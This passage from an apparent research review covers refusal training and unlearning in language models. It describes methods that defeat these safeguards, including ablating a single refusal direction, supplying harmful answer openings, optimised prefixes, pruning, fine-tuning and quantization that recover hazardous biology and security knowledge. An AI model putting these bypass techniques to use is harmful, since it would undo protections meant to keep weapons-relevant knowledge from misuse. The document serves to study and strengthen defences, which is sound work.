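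### Teaching a model to turn back

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. They used 256 such examples, and in half of the training cases the answer contained up to 100 tokens of harmful text before the switch. They also trained the model on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

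The divergence from the base model then stayed high much further into harmful answers. With 40 supplied tokens, the rate of harmful answers fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. It fell from 54.9% to 11.3% when testers varied how the model sampled its replies, and from 36.5% to 18.4% when a search program optimised the text of the request. In a comparison of general helpfulness against an older model, the model's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the refusals, though in several cases less completely.

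A second proposed measure, meant for companies that sell fine-tuning, is a training loss that keeps the probabilities of an answer's first five tokens close to their original values. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% with the new loss. The model usually learned harmless tasks about as well with the new loss as with ordinary fine-tuning, although its accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The loss protects a model only while the company controls the training, because someone who has downloaded the weights can use any loss.

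### One direction in the activations

Supplying the start of an answer gives the model some of the content that the test is meant to elicit. Ablation avoids this problem. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They found that refusal in each model depended on one direction in the activations.

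The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests with that direction intact, but mostly complied without it. Strengthening the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma-7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues report that removing the refusal direction had minimal effect on the models' other capabilities. This is a very clear case of suppression, since refusal was separate enough from the knowledge that it could be removed while the knowledge remained.

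One result in the same paper limits the claim that refusal depends on this direction alone. On a harder set of 159 requests, Llama-2 models with the direction removed but their developer's standing safety instructions in place gave harmful answers to only 4% to 23%, depending on model size. Something besides this direction evidently also contributed to refusal in that family.

Later work has found a more complicated structure. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three open models. Some concerned safety, while others concerned requests that were too vague to answer, needed abilities the model lacked, or assumed it had a human body. Each kind had its own direction, and the similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

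Strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, by nearly the same amount. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. Ablating the safety direction almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of vague or impossible requests. So refusal in general involves more than one direction, but the 2024 finding of a single direction largely holds for dangerous requests. Joad and colleagues also found that a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal together weakened every kind.

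### Does the training method matter?

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether some kinds of training produce more robust refusals. They trained each of three base models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful, and a form of preference training called ORPO. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Training | Harmful answers to 2,000 disguised requests | Harmful answers to 420 requests of seven types | Harmless requests refused |
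|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

Preference training gave the lowest rates of harmful answers in all three models, but Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful answers to 21.8% of the disguised requests and Qwen3-8B to 18.8%. Training with reasoning produced refusal directions that differed from those of the other two methods, which resembled each other. In Llama and Qwen, it also made the refusal signal build up gradually through the layers instead of peaking in the middle.

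No method combined the three properties the researchers wanted: refusal that does not depend on a few components, little loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. They attribute the differences to the training method and not only to the data. This is less certain for ORPO, which needs pairs of replies and so used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods shared a set of 20,000.

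### The wrapper account of fine-tuning

Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves an existing capability in place and adds a small transformation, which they call a *wrapper*, on top of it. If f is the original capability and g the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)).

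One experiment used a small model whose abilities the researchers could control. The model learned to count the letter "a" in strings and was then fine-tuned to count "b" instead. Every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could keep counting "a" and add one. Given a string with two "a"s and six "b"s, a model doing this would answer 3 instead of 6.

Three tests supported this explanation. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and damaged the new ability, as expected if those neurons were the wrapper. A linear probe could still read the number of "a"s from the activations. The model also relearned to count "a" perfectly in about 3,000 steps, while a model that had learned to count only "b" needed 4,500. This gap is modest, but it was much larger when the model's original training had also included many examples of counting "b".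 The old ability then returned within 100 to 1,000 steps.

Fine-tuning did change the model's underlying computation when it used a higher *learning rate*, which means larger changes to the weights at each step, and data that did not allow the shortcut. Jain and colleagues therefore conclude that fine-tuning can alter capabilities but rarely does.

In their most useful experiment for the question of removal, they trained language models to write simple children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. A control had never seen a story with a twist. They then trained all the models, including the control, on stories with twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for the control and for the most effective treatment, at two learning rates.

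| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw a twist | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |
| Fine-tuned to stop, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned to stop, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |

Judged by their stories, the treated models and the control were the same at the start, but the treated models relearned faster. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples, so the individual figures are rough. But the training loss shows the same gap. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the treated models, and the control's loss never fell as low.

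### Toxic components that stayed in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in preference training on ordinary language. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model that readily writes insults and obscenities, and first located the parts of the model responsible for them.

Each layer of such a model contains a block of several thousand units, and the block's output is

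Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Here x is the activation vector entering the block, and σ is a function that is close to zero for negative inputs and roughly equal to its input for large positive ones. Each unit i has a *key* kᵢ, which determines how strongly it responds to x, and a *value* vᵢ, which it adds to the activations when it responds. Some of the values made offensive words more likely. Subtracting one of them from the activations lowered the average toxicity of the model's replies, which an automated tool scored from 0 to 1, from 0.453 to 0.305.

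The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer harmless continuations. Toxicity on 1,199 provocative prompts fell to 0.208, and the model still predicted ordinary text nearly as well. But the weights had hardly changed. Every set of parameters, including the toxic keys and values, had a similarity above 0.99 to its state before training.

Training had changed the activations, x. Tiny changes to many earlier units added up to a consistent shift that moved x away from the toxic keys. In an invented example, the shift lowers x · k for a toxic unit from 2 to 0.5. The unit then adds only about a quarter as much of its offensive value to the activations, although neither k nor v has changed. Making the key four times as long would bring the product back to 2.

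Lee and colleagues confirmed this by lengthening the keys of just seven toxic units. Toxicity rose to 0.458, and the model's predictions of ordinary text did not get worse. The close match with the original 0.453 means little by itself, because lengthening the keys amplifies the units and the result depends on how much longer the keys become. The unchanged weights are stronger evidence that the training bypassed the toxic units rather than removing them.

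Jain and colleagues could often trace a wrapper to a few neurons, while Lee and colleagues found a shift spread over many layers. Lee and colleagues suspect the shift is spread out because preference training includes a term that penalises departures from the original model, which favours many small changes over a few large ones, but they did not test this.

### Attempts at deeper change

When refusal depends on an opening phrase or a single direction, one improvement is to train the model to refuse without them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DeepRefusal. During training, the method switches off the refusal direction at random layers and positions and starts some answers with harmful text, and the model must still refuse.

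They compared it with other defences on Llama-3-8B. The table shows the rate of harmful answers in three of their tests.

| Test | Original chat model | More refusal training | Qi and colleagues' remedy | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 92.5% | 83.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% |
| Request disguised as code | 87.1% | 58.8% | 46.7% | 0.2% |

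The 2024 remedy blocked the attack it was designed for but did little against ablation. DeepRefusal blocked all three attacks, including disguised requests, which it had not been trained on. It was less effective on other models. Llama-2-7B still gave harmful answers 36.9% of the time when the refusal direction was ablated, and Mistral-7B did so for 73.5% of disguised requests.

General ability fell only slightly on most measures. Llama-3-8B's accuracy in school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 72.4%, and its conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Xie and colleagues report a far larger drop in mathematics, to 42.8%, for *circuit breakers*, a rival method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful requests. But their results for Mistral contain the same two scores, so this is probably a copying error.

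They explicitly leave out recovery by further training. Their results therefore show that refusal can withstand prompting and ablation tests, but they don't show what retraining the model would recover.

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove the toxic features that Lee and colleagues had found intact. Their method, REPO, also learns from pairs of replies. It uses adversarial training to keep a small classifier from distinguishing toxic from harmless replies by the activations at each token. A second term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original's. Elazar and Goldberg had used adversarial training in a similar way on tweets, but a newly trained classifier could still detect the information they had tried to remove, so defeating one classifier is weak evidence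 of removal.

The researchers therefore ran several tests of whether the toxicity could be recovered. On provocative prompts, GPT-2 medium had a toxicity of 0.513 before treatment, 0.224 after DPO and 0.206 after REPO. When a search program optimised the prompts with help from the original model, toxicity rose to 0.660 in the DPO model but only to 0.208 in the REPO model. Further training on a few toxic examples raised it to 0.357 in the DPO model and 0.294 in the REPO model. There was no control model that had never been trained on toxic text, so some of the rise after further training may be new learning rather than recovery.

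Another of their tests avoids this difficulty because it involves no training. The researchers measured the average shift each treatment had caused in the activations and cancelled it. On GPT-2 medium, toxicity after REPO rose from 0.206 to 0.308, almost the same as the 0.315 after DPO, so at least part of REPO's effect on this model was suppression. On the larger Gemma-2B, the same test raised toxicity only from 0.215 to 0.217, and further training on toxic examples raised it to 0.257, about half of the original 0.486.

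## Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, so anyone who gets around the refusals can use it. Such knowledge includes some biology and computer security that could help a person make a weapon or attack a power grid. In 2024, a large group of researchers proposed removing the knowledge itself, so that getting around the refusals would gain a user nothing. They published a test for hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. The method did very well on the test, but within months two other teams had recovered most of the knowledge.

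### A benchmark of neighbouring facts

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released 3,668 expert-written multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

Publishing the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the experts wrote proxy questions about precursors, neighbours and components of those facts. They also set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues used these as a private test and found that a model scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. So unlearning affected more than the published questions.

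They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to plan an attack. The first inference is reasonable for an untreated model but much weaker for one that its developer has trained until the score fell.

### Pushing activations towards noise

The unlearning method, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), works on activations instead of outputs. It uses a forget set of biology papers and security-related documents, and a retain set of Wikipedia text. It doesn't use the WMDP questions. At one fairly early layer, training compares the activations h(t) at each token t with a target. There are two loss terms:

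L_forget = E[ average over tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² ]

L_retain = E[ average over tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² ]

Here u is a random direction chosen once before training, c sets how far to push, and h₀(t) is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The total loss is L_forget + α·L_retain.

The first term moves activations on all hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless vector, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. For example, if each activation had two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the target would be (6, 8). A hazardous token with activation (1, 2) would have a loss of 5² + 6² = 61, which would reach zero only at (6, 8). An ordinary token whose activation drifted from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9) would have a loss of only 0.02, but multiplying it by α, which Li and colleagues set to 1,200 for one model, would raise it to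 24.

Large activations seem to cause the damage. In an earlier version of the method, Li and colleagues steered activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. They found that the method worked because it made the activations larger, and that a random direction of the same size worked equally well. Later layers have trouble processing these large activations, and the model produces gibberish on hazardous topics.

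### Why it looked successful

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models, covering only biology and computer security. They left out chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
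| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

Older methods did far worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, one of the better methods for forgetting images, left the biology score at 43.8% and cut the conversation score to 1.43. But RMU did damage knowledge closely related to what it targeted. Yi-34B's score fell from 57.2% to 22.3% on ordinary virology questions and from 84.0% to 46.0% on computer security.

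Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, at every layer of the treated model. It did only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that RMU does not merely hide the information. They also ran an automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer. It succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B and failed after 2,500 steps on the treated one, but they tried only one question per subject.

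The probe result is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues took it to be, because a probe reads activations, and RMU is designed to fill those with noise whenever the topic is hazardous. The weights that store the knowledge could be intact. They raise this possibility themselves, writing that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also found that further training on the security documents restored the model's score on security questions. They treated this recovery as outside the method's purpose, since a company that keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning.

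### Gradient ascent and its gentler successor

Two other common methods act on the model's outputs. Ordinary training minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to a text. *Gradient ascent* reverses the sign for the forget set:

L_GA = E[log p]

This loss has no lower bound and keeps falling as p approaches zero, so training never converges and eventually damages the model's other capabilities. A common fix, called gradient difference, adds the ordinary loss on a retain set.

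*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) borrows from the preference training used for refusals. It keeps the worse reply in the DPO loss and drops the better one:

L_NPO = −(2/β) E[log σ(−β log N)]

N is the same ratio as in the DPO loss, and this loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it shows that each training step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2N^β / (1 + N^β). With β = 1, this factor starts at 1, because N starts at 1. Once the text has become a hundred times less likely, the factor is about 0.02, so the steps are much smaller than those of gradient ascent, which would still be at full strength.

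### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearning differs from training a model to refuse. They used three versions of Zephyr-7B: the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, one they trained with NPO and a retain loss, and one they trained with DPO to refuse questions about the same hazardous topics. They counted unlearning as a failure if, in any test, they could recover much of the score either without changing the weights or by training on data largely unrelated to the lost knowledge.

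The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, except in the last row. In every case, the model's answer is whichever of the four letters it gave the highest probability, so that a refusal does not count as ignorance.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery test (original model: 64.4%) | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the answer from earlier layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
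| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Switching off about 1–2% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Optimised text in front of the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Training on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Training on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| MMLU, no recovery test (original model: 58.1%) | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

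Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly obscures knowledge. Their results for RMU support a stronger conclusion, because RMU was easier to undo than refusal training in every test except the one that reads answers from earlier layers. That test resembles the probe Li and colleagues had used to declare success.

The direction test is the clearest evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, because it fully restored the score without changing the weights. Łucki and colleagues found the directions by comparing the treated model's activations with the original's. One fixed direction per layer cannot hold the answers to 1,273 questions, so this didn't put the knowledge back, unlike the experiment in which researchers copied bird features into an image classifier. Łucki's team also built a version of the test that doesn't need the original model.

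The results with ten examples from the retain set also suggest that the model still had the hazardous knowledge, since those examples contained only general biology. The results with five examples from the forget set are slightly weaker evidence, but five documents could not plausibly have taught a model so many answers.

NPO was the most resistant method. Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in it, but it also lowered general knowledge scores by six points, compared with one for RMU. Without a control model that never learned the biology, we can't tell how much of NPO's resistance comes from lost hazardous knowledge and how much from general damage.

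The optimised prefixes that recovered the most correct multiple-choice answers from the RMU model did not always restore its ability to converse. Some prefixes made it converse normally again about hazardous topics, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Retraining a model on the material it was meant to forget, as in the Harry Potter experiment, makes it hard to separate recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a method that avoids this problem.

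Under one strict definition, an unlearning method removes the answer to a question if the weights it produces would be the same had the true answer been different. An example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, which nobody could reliably guess. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) must be zero, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method and Y is the answer.

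To estimate this, they make the model unlearn a set of mutually independent facts, then retrain it on one part of the set, T, and test it on the rest, V. For example, a model can't infer when Juan Carlos became King of Spain from the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If retraining on Pac-Man and other events raises the model's accuracy on Juan Carlos, the date must still have been in the weights, and retraining has only undone a general suppression of dates.

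Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. They tested four kinds of fact: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from unrelated MMLU subjects, a trimmed version of WMDP, and invented birthdays that they first taught the model. They trimmed WMDP because many of its questions overlap or share a template, and their filter kept 785 of 3,260. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. The unlearning data stated the facts in plain sentences, while the retraining and test data were multiple-choice questions, so that a change of format alone would not look like removal.

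"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on texts that state wrong answers. The settings used lowered the model's accuracy on other knowledge by no more than 5%. For all the facts learned in pretraining, retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts brought its accuracy on the rest close to the original level.

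### What the 88% measures

The headline result is that the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy. The exact measure is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

Both models are retrained because practice with the question format might help any model a little. The 88% is therefore the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original's, both measured after retraining, rather than the share of facts that came back or the share of the loss that retraining reversed. For example, the ratio is 88% if the original scores 80% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 70.4%. But both could get 25% by guessing, and if that is subtracted from each score, the unlearned model has recovered about 83% of what the original knew. A model that had lost every fact would still have a ratio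 of 25/80, or 31%. So the 88% somewhat overstates what the attack recovered, but it is far higher than removal would give.

For the birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which is near what guessing would produce if the original model knew nearly all the dates. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is superficial and easier to remove, which fits the wrapper account of Jain and colleagues. Many unlearning benchmarks teach a model invented facts and then test whether a method removes them, so they may overstate how well the method would work on knowledge from ordinary training.

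As a control, Deeb and Roger also took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, close to chance, so the facts were independent. An earlier version of the dataset had accidentally given some names more than one birthday, and with that version, retraining had seemed to recover the information for all three unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger found the mistake because of a reviewer's question.

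They also tested whether retraining recovers facts when a model hides them for some people but not others. They taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to withhold some people's birthdays and keep giving others', so the withheld dates must still have been stored in the first half. Accuracy on those dates fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

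The test can still miss hidden knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also works only for independent facts, which excludes skills such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next.

### Tampering and rounding

In 2025 Zora Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods across a range of attacks, some working through prompts and others tampering with the model's weights or activations. All eight methods were vulnerable to some degree, and at most 16 steps of further training could undo leading ones. Tampering tests predicted how well new prompting attacks would do, though they tended to overestimate it. Developers who plan to offer a model only through an interface therefore have a reason to run tampering tests, even though customers could not tamper with the model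 themselves.

*Quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, can bring back unlearned knowledge even when nobody is trying to recover it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities left 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, and 83% after quantization to four bits.

Rounding the weights probably restores the knowledge because these methods change the weights very little, in order to spare everything else. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, an original weight of 0.52 and an unlearned weight of 0.54 both become 0.5, which undoes the unlearning. Rounding adds no information about the forget set, so the model must be recovering the knowledge rather than relearning it. Zhang and colleagues worked with news articles and books rather than hazardous knowledge, but the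 mechanism doesn't depend on the subject.

### When prompts and probes find little

Not every later test went against unlearning. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested models treated with eight unlearning methods. They used only the models' answers and the probabilities of the four answer letters, both of which a customer could see. They rewrote the WMDP biology questions as conversations or poems, translated them, removed technical terms, or put unrelated text in front of them.

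One method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), clearly failed. It had lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 66.5% to about 30%, but putting unrelated Hindi text before the question raised the score to 57.3%, and probes then found the answers in the model's activations. No variant of the prompt raised the score by a comparable amount after RMU, and probes again found nothing meaningful. The prompts also failed against TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, and against a form of circuit breaking. Jang, Hossain and colleagues describe RMU and TAR as robust, and suggest that RMU actually removes the knowledge.

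For RMU, this conflicts with the 64.7% that Łucki and colleagues recovered from the same base model with the same treatment. The measurements are compatible, but only one interpretation can be right. Removing a direction from the activations brought the answers back without adding any, so they were still in the weights. The failure of a dozen or so rephrasings cannot outweigh that evidence. It shows how much a tester can get with ordinary prompts, which is useful to know about a model that people can reach only through an interface. Even for such a model, it is only limited reassurance, because Łucki and colleagues also reached 53.9% by putting optimised text before the question. They needed access to the model's internals to find that text, but not to use it.

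Much of RMU's low score also comes from replies that did not answer the question. In the 2025 tests, only 40% of its replies were one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were right, well above chance. The researchers scored all other replies as guesses, at 25%, which brought the average down to about 31%.

### Where the knowledge stays

RMU has an unusually simple weakness: it adds nearly the same disturbance for every hazardous text, so the disturbance is easy to find and subtract. In July 2024 Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, who called RMU "mostly shallow", removed a single direction at all layers, and the model scored 54.2% on the biology questions. Łucki and colleagues removed a separate direction at each layer and recovered the rest of the lost accuracy.

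Methods that work on outputs seem to leave the knowledge behind in a different way. In 2024 Yihuai Hong and colleagues searched two open models for *concept vectors*, sets of weights that each encode a particular concept, similar to the toxic values Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mainly kept the model from using them. Deleting the vectors directly removed much more of the knowledge and made the model harder to manipulate. *Erase or Hide?* gives a complementary explanation, that "spurious unlearning neurons" block the old knowledge.

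These findings show a limitation of classifying methods by their purpose, as the survey by Ren and colleagues does. The classification helps in checking a developer's claims, because a developer who aims at removal has accepted a harder test than one who aims at suppression. But a method's purpose may differ from its effect. Li and colleagues intended RMU to remove knowledge, for example, but the method suppressed that knowledge instead. The survey itself discusses evidence that many methods intended to remove knowledge behave like methods intended to suppress it.

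Another example shows why benchmark scores can't distinguish removal from suppression. According to Łucki and colleagues, Embedding-Corrupted Prompts outperformed all other methods at the time, although it only filters the user's text before it reaches the model and leaves the weights unchanged. They excluded it from their study because it doesn't meet their definition of unlearning.

### Remedies and how well they held

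AdapRMU, a refinement of RMU, adjusts the size of the push to the size of the activations it acts on. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs activations without regard to which features carry the dangerous knowledge, and proposes a more selective disturbance. This could spare neighbouring subjects such as virology, but the method still works by disturbing activations. Researchers still use RMU for comparison, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

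Others have tried to make relearning harder. RepNoise adds noise to the activations that represent harmful content to resist later fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested it on a model supplied by its developers and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model, though they had to search more widely over training settings than for other methods. The developers of TAR, another such method, found that it is vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters, and Łucki and colleagues note that it stops some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others.

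Łucki and colleagues recommend combining NPO, which best resisted attempts to recover the knowledge, with methods that act on activations. They also recommend editing the places where a model stores the knowledge, as Hong and colleagues did. A more drastic remedy is distillation, in which a new network learns only from the treated model's outputs.

Robust unlearning often reduces a model's general ability, which the headline scores don't show. In the 2025 prompt tests, TAR, RepNoise, gradient difference and a strengthened version of RMU all resisted the rewritten questions, but all four scored lower than their base models on general knowledge. Jang, Hossain and colleagues caution that part of this resistance may be due to lost ability.

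## Copying the outputs of a model that never learned the skill

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a network that had learned a skill and trained it to copy the outputs of a control that had never learned it. This is the best possible target for unlearning, and neither gradient ascent nor RMU aims for it. The network copied the outputs almost perfectly, yet it regained the skill much faster than the control learned it.

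### Two languages and four operations

The researchers trained small models from scratch so that training a control would be practical. The main model had 100 million parameters and was trained on about two billion tokens of web text, half in English and half in Korean. The control had the same architecture and was trained on only the English half. They measured each model's knowledge of a language by its loss on new text, which is the average of −log p per token, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token. A lower loss means better predictions.

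A parallel experiment used 300-million-parameter models trained on arithmetic equations and word problems, with multiplication and division as the skills to remove. The full model trained on all four operations, while the control trained only on addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of the other two.

### Nearly the same outputs, a much faster return

The researchers then trained the full model to copy the control. At each position in a text, the control assigns a probability to every possible next token v, and the training minimised the KL divergence

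Σ P_control(v) · log(P_control(v) / P_full(v)).

If the control splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the full model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. If the full model gives them 51% and 49%, it is 0.0002. The texts were in both English and Korean, so the full model also learned to imitate the control's guesses on Korean, which the control had never seen. The divergence fell almost to zero.

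Finally, they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean that the full model had originally been trained on. They repeated the test at ten learning rates and compared the models on whichever rate brought back the most Korean. The full model regained Korean quickly, while the control learned it much more slowly. The gap appeared at every learning rate, and the pattern was the same for multiplication and division.

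A network can therefore match the ideal outputs on both kinds of text without having lost the skill. Yong and colleagues proved only that such networks can exist, but here ordinary training produced one, and it still had a head start in relearning the skill. The result also means that a poor choice of target cannot fully explain why earlier unlearning methods failed.

It does not show that training on outputs can never remove a skill, since the researchers tried only one recipe in each setting. It also does not show what stayed in the weights. The full model may have kept Korean grammar and vocabulary, or only a good way of representing Korean characters. Either would give it a head start over the control, so neither counts as removal, but the difference would matter to someone worried about a dangerous skill.

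### The same outputs in new weights

Copying the control's outputs is a form of distillation, with the control as the *teacher* and the copying network as the *student*. Lee, Foote and colleagues repeated it with a student that started from random weights, using the same teacher, texts and loss as for the full model. This student also came to match the control, and when they trained it on Korean, it learned about as slowly as the control did.

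The two students produced nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning must come from the weights they started with. The fresh student had also trained on Korean documents, but only to match the control's uninformed predictions, not to predict the actual next token.

The students also differed in how much training they had received, because the full model had completed one training run before it began copying. Extra training might make a network quicker to learn anything. The experiment did not include the network that would test this, one trained on English and some third language before it copied the control. But when the researchers later damaged a model's weights and repaired them, the models that needed the most repair training relearned most slowly, which is hard to explain if extra training caused faster relearning.

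Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, draws a much broader conclusion in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). He argues that networks don't store skills separately, so the weights that support one skill support many others, and removing it takes work in proportion to how much of that structure has to change. He suggests that looking for a robust unlearning method that takes little work may be misguided. The experiment is consistent with his argument, but two pairs of small models can't establish it.

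### An unlearned model as the teacher

Developers who want to remove a skill don't have a model that never learned it, and if they did, they could simply use that model. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore copied the outputs of a model treated with an ordinary unlearning method instead. They tried gradient difference, RMU and *maximum entropy* (MaxEnt), which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about the loss from guessing evenly among the 256,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

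The treated models relearned quickly, as in earlier studies. Fresh students trained on their outputs relearned much more slowly, and in some cases almost as slowly as the control. In effect, distillation transfers the teacher's behavior without its suppressed capabilities.

Distillation works only if unlearning suppresses the skill well in the teacher. On arithmetic, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and cut addition and subtraction to 62%, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt. The student of the RMU model also relearned more easily. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, reports a clearer failure. A small model was made to unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, but a fresh student distilled from it still relearned the skill easily.

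This is probably because a teacher's probabilities contain more than its most likely answer. One of the researchers gives the example of a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. The student's training text mentions only the public location. But when a sentence is about to name the location, a teacher that knows both will give both a high probability, so the student learns the secret location without reading it.

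Bruce Lee hoped that starting the student from random weights would also block hidden traits unrelated to the text, such as a preference for a certain animal. Earlier experiments had found that these traits pass from teacher to student only if both start from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that they can also pass between different models, though far less strongly. They trained small models on number sequences written by a teacher with a favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students favoured the animal more than any comparison student whose teacher had no preference, and the median increase in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. All these students were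 already trained language models, so the effect on a student with random weights could be different.

### Damaging the weights part of the way

Distilling a model into an untrained network takes about as much compute as training one from scratch. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore developed *UNDO* (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), a three-step version that uses less compute.

1. *Suppress.* Apply an ordinary unlearning method, using a small amount of labelled data.
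2. *Add noise.* Copy the suppressed model and damage the copy's weights.
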